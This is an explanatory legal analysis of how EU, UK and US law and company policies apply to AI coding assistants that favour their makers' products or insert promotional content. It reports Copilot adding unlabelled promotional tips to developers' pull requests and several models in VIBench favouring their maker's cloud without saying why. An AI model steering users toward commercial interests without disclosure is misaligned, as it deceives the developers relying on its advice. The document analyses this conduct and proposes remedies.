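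The Act presumes that a large company is a gatekeeper if its service has at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A specialised tool like Claude Code probably doesn't meet these thresholds. The Commission can also designate a service on other grounds, such as how hard it is for users to leave. It did so in December 2026 for Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, which now have six months to comply (Data Governance Signal's *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*).

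Those two designations don't stop an assistant from favouring its maker's cloud, because the Act's definition of ranking covers search engines, marketplaces, social networks, video platforms and virtual assistants, but not cloud services. Azure has new duties, but Article 6(5) still doesn't apply when GitHub Copilot recommends Azure.

Google's AI recommendations come closest to being covered by Article 6(5) of the EU's Digital Markets Act, because Google Search is a designated service and the Commission monitors AI tools inside such services. The article plausibly applies if a developer asks Search's AI where to store files and it recommends Google Cloud. It does not apply if the developer asks Gemini in a code editor. An auditor should therefore record which product gave each answer, as well as which model.

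Ordinary EU competition law covers any dominant company, whether or not it is designated as a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. In 2024 the Court of Justice upheld the Google Shopping fine but said that whether favouring one's own products is unlawful depends on the circumstances. Anyone complaining about a coding assistant would first have to show that the assistant's maker dominates some market, which is hard while several large companies compete to sell agents.

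### Explaining a ranking

Regulation 2019/1150, known as the Platform-to-Business Regulation, has lighter requirements but applies to more companies. Search engines of any size must publish the main factors that determine their rankings, disclose whether payment can affect those rankings, and describe any special treatment of their own goods. Marketplaces must give similar explanations to the businesses that sell through them.

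Most coding assistants are neither marketplaces nor search engines under this regulation. A marketplace has contracts with businesses that sell to consumers, whereas an assistant has no contract with the people whose packages it installs. ChatGPT's search function is more likely to qualify as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission and OpenAI have treated it as one since 2024 under the Digital Services Act, which defines the term in nearly the same way.

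The regulation is still in force but may soon be repealed. The Commission's Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify EU digital law, would repeal it, and the Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text on the Digital Omnibus* (2026) kept the repeal in May. The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October and will next negotiate with the Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Two weeks before that agreement, the Parliament's groups still disagreed widely (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*).

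Kennedys' *Repeals effected by the Digital Omnibus Regulation proposal* describes the repeals as consolidation, with the working rules moving into other laws. This is doubtful for rankings, because the Digital Markets Act applies only to gatekeepers. The Act also takes definitions, including that of a search engine, from the P2B Regulation. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, therefore argues that legislators must renegotiate the Act before repealing the regulation, and should adapt the Act to AI in the same negotiations.

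The Digital Services Act may be more useful to auditors. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess certain risks to society, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. It must also publish a searchable record of the advertisements it shows, including who paid for each one. An auditor could use that record to list advertisers whose products ChatGPT also recommends.

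The EU's search engine designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves pages but not the chat function, according to Stan (2026) in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for including the chat function as a "related system", but nobody has tested it. Codex is even further from the designation's scope. The risks OpenAI must assess include harm to consumer protection but not unfairness to competing suppliers.

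### Hidden advertising when the user is a business

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans outright showing search results without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or paid rankings. It also bans using editorial content to promote a product without making clear that a trader paid for the promotion. More generally, a company misleads consumers if it hides the commercial purpose of a message in a way that could affect what they decide to buy or use.

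These rules protect consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. They cover someone building a hobby website but not a developer using the same assistant at work, where most package choices that matter to companies happen.

Other laws partly fill this gap for business customers. Article 6 of the e-Commerce Directive requires any commercial communication in an online service to be clearly identifiable as such, along with the person on whose behalf it appears. This duty isn't limited to communications with consumers, but it exempts information that someone compiles independently, particularly without payment. A separate directive bans advertising that deceives businesses, and Germany's unfair competition law bans hiding a commercial purpose from business customers as well as consumers. An auditor with a business client should start with the e-Commerce Directive, because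 the auditor would need to show only that the message was promotional and that the reader couldn't tell.

The United Kingdom has similar rules under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Act bans showing consumers paid search results without disclosing the payment, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine offenders up to 10% of worldwide turnover without going to court. In October 2025 the authority gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allows the authority to impose rules on fair ranking. The status covers the AI answers in Google Search but not the Gemini assistant, which is much the same boundary as in the EU.

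### United States law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choice. Section 5 protects business users better than EU law does, since a federal court accepted in *FTC v. IFC Credit* (2008) that the "consumers" it protects can include small businesses.

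The FTC's EndorsementGuides explain how the agency applies section 5 of the FTC Act to recommendations. If a message seems to give somebody's independent opinion, any connection between that party and the seller that people wouldn't expect must be clearly disclosed. Since 2023 the Guides have covered an endorser that only appears to be a person or institution, which could include an AI assistant. *The Luring Test*, an FTC staff post from the same year, says people should know when a commercial relationship leads an AI product to steer them. Neither text is binding law, so the FTC would still have to prove deception under section 5.

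The law is less clear about ownership than about payment. People expect a company to praise its own products, but a user who accepts Bun from Claude Code may not know that Anthropic owns it. A 2024 FTC rule bars a business from presenting an entity it controls as a source of independent reviews of products like its own, and violations carry civil penalties. It is untested whether a coding assistant counts as such an entity and whether its recommendations count as reviews.

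US antitrust law places few limits on companies recommending their own products. Illegal tying occurs when a seller with market power over one product makes customers take a second product to get the first, so a recommendation that the user can refuse is not tying. Monopolisation requires monopoly power and conduct that excludes rivals, and the courts recognise no general duty to treat rivals equally. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have banned self-preferencing by the largest platforms, but Congress never passed it. In a pending suit against Amazon, the FTC alleges, among other things, that the company biased its shop's search results towards its own products.

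### What the companies promise

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In an earlier version, OpenAI told models to be objective by default and to avoid steering users with an agenda (OpenAI). According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, developers may customise the models but may not feign neutrality while secretly pushing an agenda. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

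That promise doesn't mention training data or rewards, and accidental bias wouldn't break it. OpenAI says some of its commitments go "beyond directly measurable model behavior". These promises predate October 29, 2026, when OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, and honesty and transparency. Anyone relying on an older promise would need to check that the current text still contains it.

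Anthropic's constitution, the document it uses to shape Claude's character, goes further on the company's own products. Under it, Claude should assess them as candidly as anyone else's and give Anthropic's interests no special weight in its advice, apart from avoiding harm to the company. Anthropic's promise to make Bun the first choice of developers needn't conflict with this if the company does so by improving Bun, but an auditor should test whether Claude's recommendations of Bun increase faster than Bun's quality.

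GitHub's acceptable use policies forbid users to advertise in other people's accounts. Copilot's tips did something very similar, although the policies apply to users, not to GitHub. Google has long said nobody can buy a better place in its ordinary search results. Its published guidelines for the Gemini app deal mainly with harmful output and contain no comparable promise about Google's own products.

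| Promise | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub: the tips will not return to pull requests | Search public pull requests for the old wording and the hidden marker | Private repositories, and tips in new wording |
| Anthropic: no sponsored links or unrequested placements in Claude | Look for placements in a large sample of answers | An unannounced deal that affects training |
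| Anthropic: no special weight for its own interests | Compare Claude's picks with those of unaffiliated models | Why any gap exists |
| OpenAI: advertisers can't shape answers | Compare plans with and without advertisements, on the same model | How advertising revenue affects later training |
| OpenAI: no system message that intentionally compromises objectivity | Run the model in OpenAI's product and in an independent harness | The intention behind a message |

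The FTC could treat a breach of these promises as deception, as it often has when companies broke their own published privacy policies. A company that promises nothing about its own products therefore takes less legal risk than one that promises to be fair.

### Three cases

If an assistant adds an unlabelled tip about a product to a developer's work, as Copilot did, the best fit in EU law is the e-Commerce Directive, which protects developers at work and doesn't require proof of payment. GitHub could answer that Raycast paid nothing, but that answer is weak because the tip also promoted GitHub's own paid product. GitHub could also answer that any reader can see who benefits from praise of Copilot, but this is weak too, because the text appeared in a description that readers would attribute to the developer. In the US, section 5 could apply if the tip was likely to affect what people use.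 If a sponsor did pay, the Endorsement Guides and the consumer bans make the case much easier. A regulator might still not pursue a tip that the company had already withdrawn.

In the second case, an assistant favours its maker's cloud service without saying why, as several models did in VIBench. If the assistant is part of Google Search, the Digital Markets Act plausibly applies. If it is a coding agent, no self-preferencing ban applies unless the Commission designates it or someone proves dominance. The remaining legal route is a deception claim, which requires a false statement or a misleading omission. A gap between the maker's model and the controls would be useful evidence, but a complaint to a regulator should also include the fitness test.

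No current rule covers the third case, in which an assistant favours popular packages without anyone having paid for it. The assistant's maker owns none of the packages and has no hidden sponsor. Even the Platform-to-Business Regulation would only require a search engine to disclose that popularity affects its ranking. If the Commission designated an assistant, a maintainer might invoke the requirement of fair and non-discriminatory ranking conditions, which isn't limited to cases where a gatekeeper favours its own products. The gatekeeper would reply that it applies the popularity criterion equally to every package.

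From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require companies that sell software to exercise due diligence over the components in their products, including free ones. This duty will apply even when an AI agent chose the component, so the company using the assistant will be responsible for checking that a popular package is secure.

### The unpaid maintainer

Most of these laws protect commercial interests, but the maintainer of a free package often has no customers to lose. By contrast, Foundem, whose complaint started the search-neutrality movement, was a business that lost customers when Google demoted it.

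Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act is comparatively broad because it protects the products of any "third party", which could include a free package. Anyone may report a gatekeeper to the Commission, but the Commission does not have to act. A maintainer could also try a national court, though the Commission says private enforcement of the Act is still at an early stage. The Platform-to-Business Regulation is less help to maintainers of free packages because it protects people who offer goods or services to consumers in the course of business.

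In the US, anyone can complain to the FTC, but private parties cannot sue under section 5 of the FTC Act. Private antitrust claims require an injury to "business or property", and false advertising suits require harm to a commercial interest in sales or reputation. A maintainer who sells support or a paid version can meet those tests, as the creator of Tailwind CSS might. A volunteer's best argument comes from *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a copyright case in which an appeals court recognised that free software brings its authors economic benefits, including reputation, even when nobody pays for it. Extending that reasoning to a package an assistant failed to mention would be hard, because the maintainer would also have to prove that fair treatment would have brought more users.

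OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude deal with users and with developers who build on the models. They also give package authors no way to contest a recommendation. A maintainer's most practical option is probably to publish a careful test, or to persuade a foundation or a company that depends on the package to complain.

### Whether to add new duties

The argument for new duties is mainly that outsiders can see a tilt but not its cause, because only the maker has the training data, the rewards and the old system prompts. Once the maker retires a model, nobody outside can repeat the test. Three kinds of duty would address this:

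- **Disclosure.** Before an install, the assistant would say if its maker owns the product or receives money from its vendor. For Bun, the permission prompt could add "owned by Anthropic".
- **Logs.** The agent would give the user a record of what it read and installed, and the maker would keep dated copies of its system prompts and a list of changes to the default model.
- **Audit access.** Approved researchers could test models under controlled conditions and see some of the maker's records.

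The Digital Services Act provides a model for giving auditors access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is using the Act's access rules to investigate whether Google's AI answers take visitors away from news sites. A study of whether AI answers take users away from packages would need much the same data.

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that Manne founded, argues against making AI its own category in the Digital Markets Act. In its response to the Commission's consultation, the group calls this "inappropriate and counterproductive" because AI covers many different technologies and a single label would confuse enforcement (ICLE). That is a good objection to designating AI as a whole, but a weaker one to designating a particular assistant for what it does. The law firm Hogan Lovells likewise advises starting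 from what a tool does, since chatbots, virtual assistants and autonomous agents may fall under different EU rules.

There are stronger objections. Nobody has yet measured how much today's agents change package adoption, so legislators can't say how much harm the duties would prevent. Complete logs contain private code and sometimes passwords. Large makers can afford audits more easily than small ones, so a broad duty could help the large companies it was meant to restrain. Users can already protect themselves somewhat by naming a package in the request or changing agents, but they won't know to do so if they don't know that the agent favors certain packages. This is the best reason to start with disclosure.

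Disclosure of ownership and payment is worth requiring now. It would burden makers little because they already have the facts, and it would help business users whom consumer law doesn't cover. Logs should stay with the user, who can decide whether to show them to an auditor. Requiring audit access is reasonable for assistants with tens of millions of users, but harder to justify for every maker. A legal duty to correct popularity bias would be premature, because a regulator would have to decide which package better suits each task, and researchers can't yet do that reliably.
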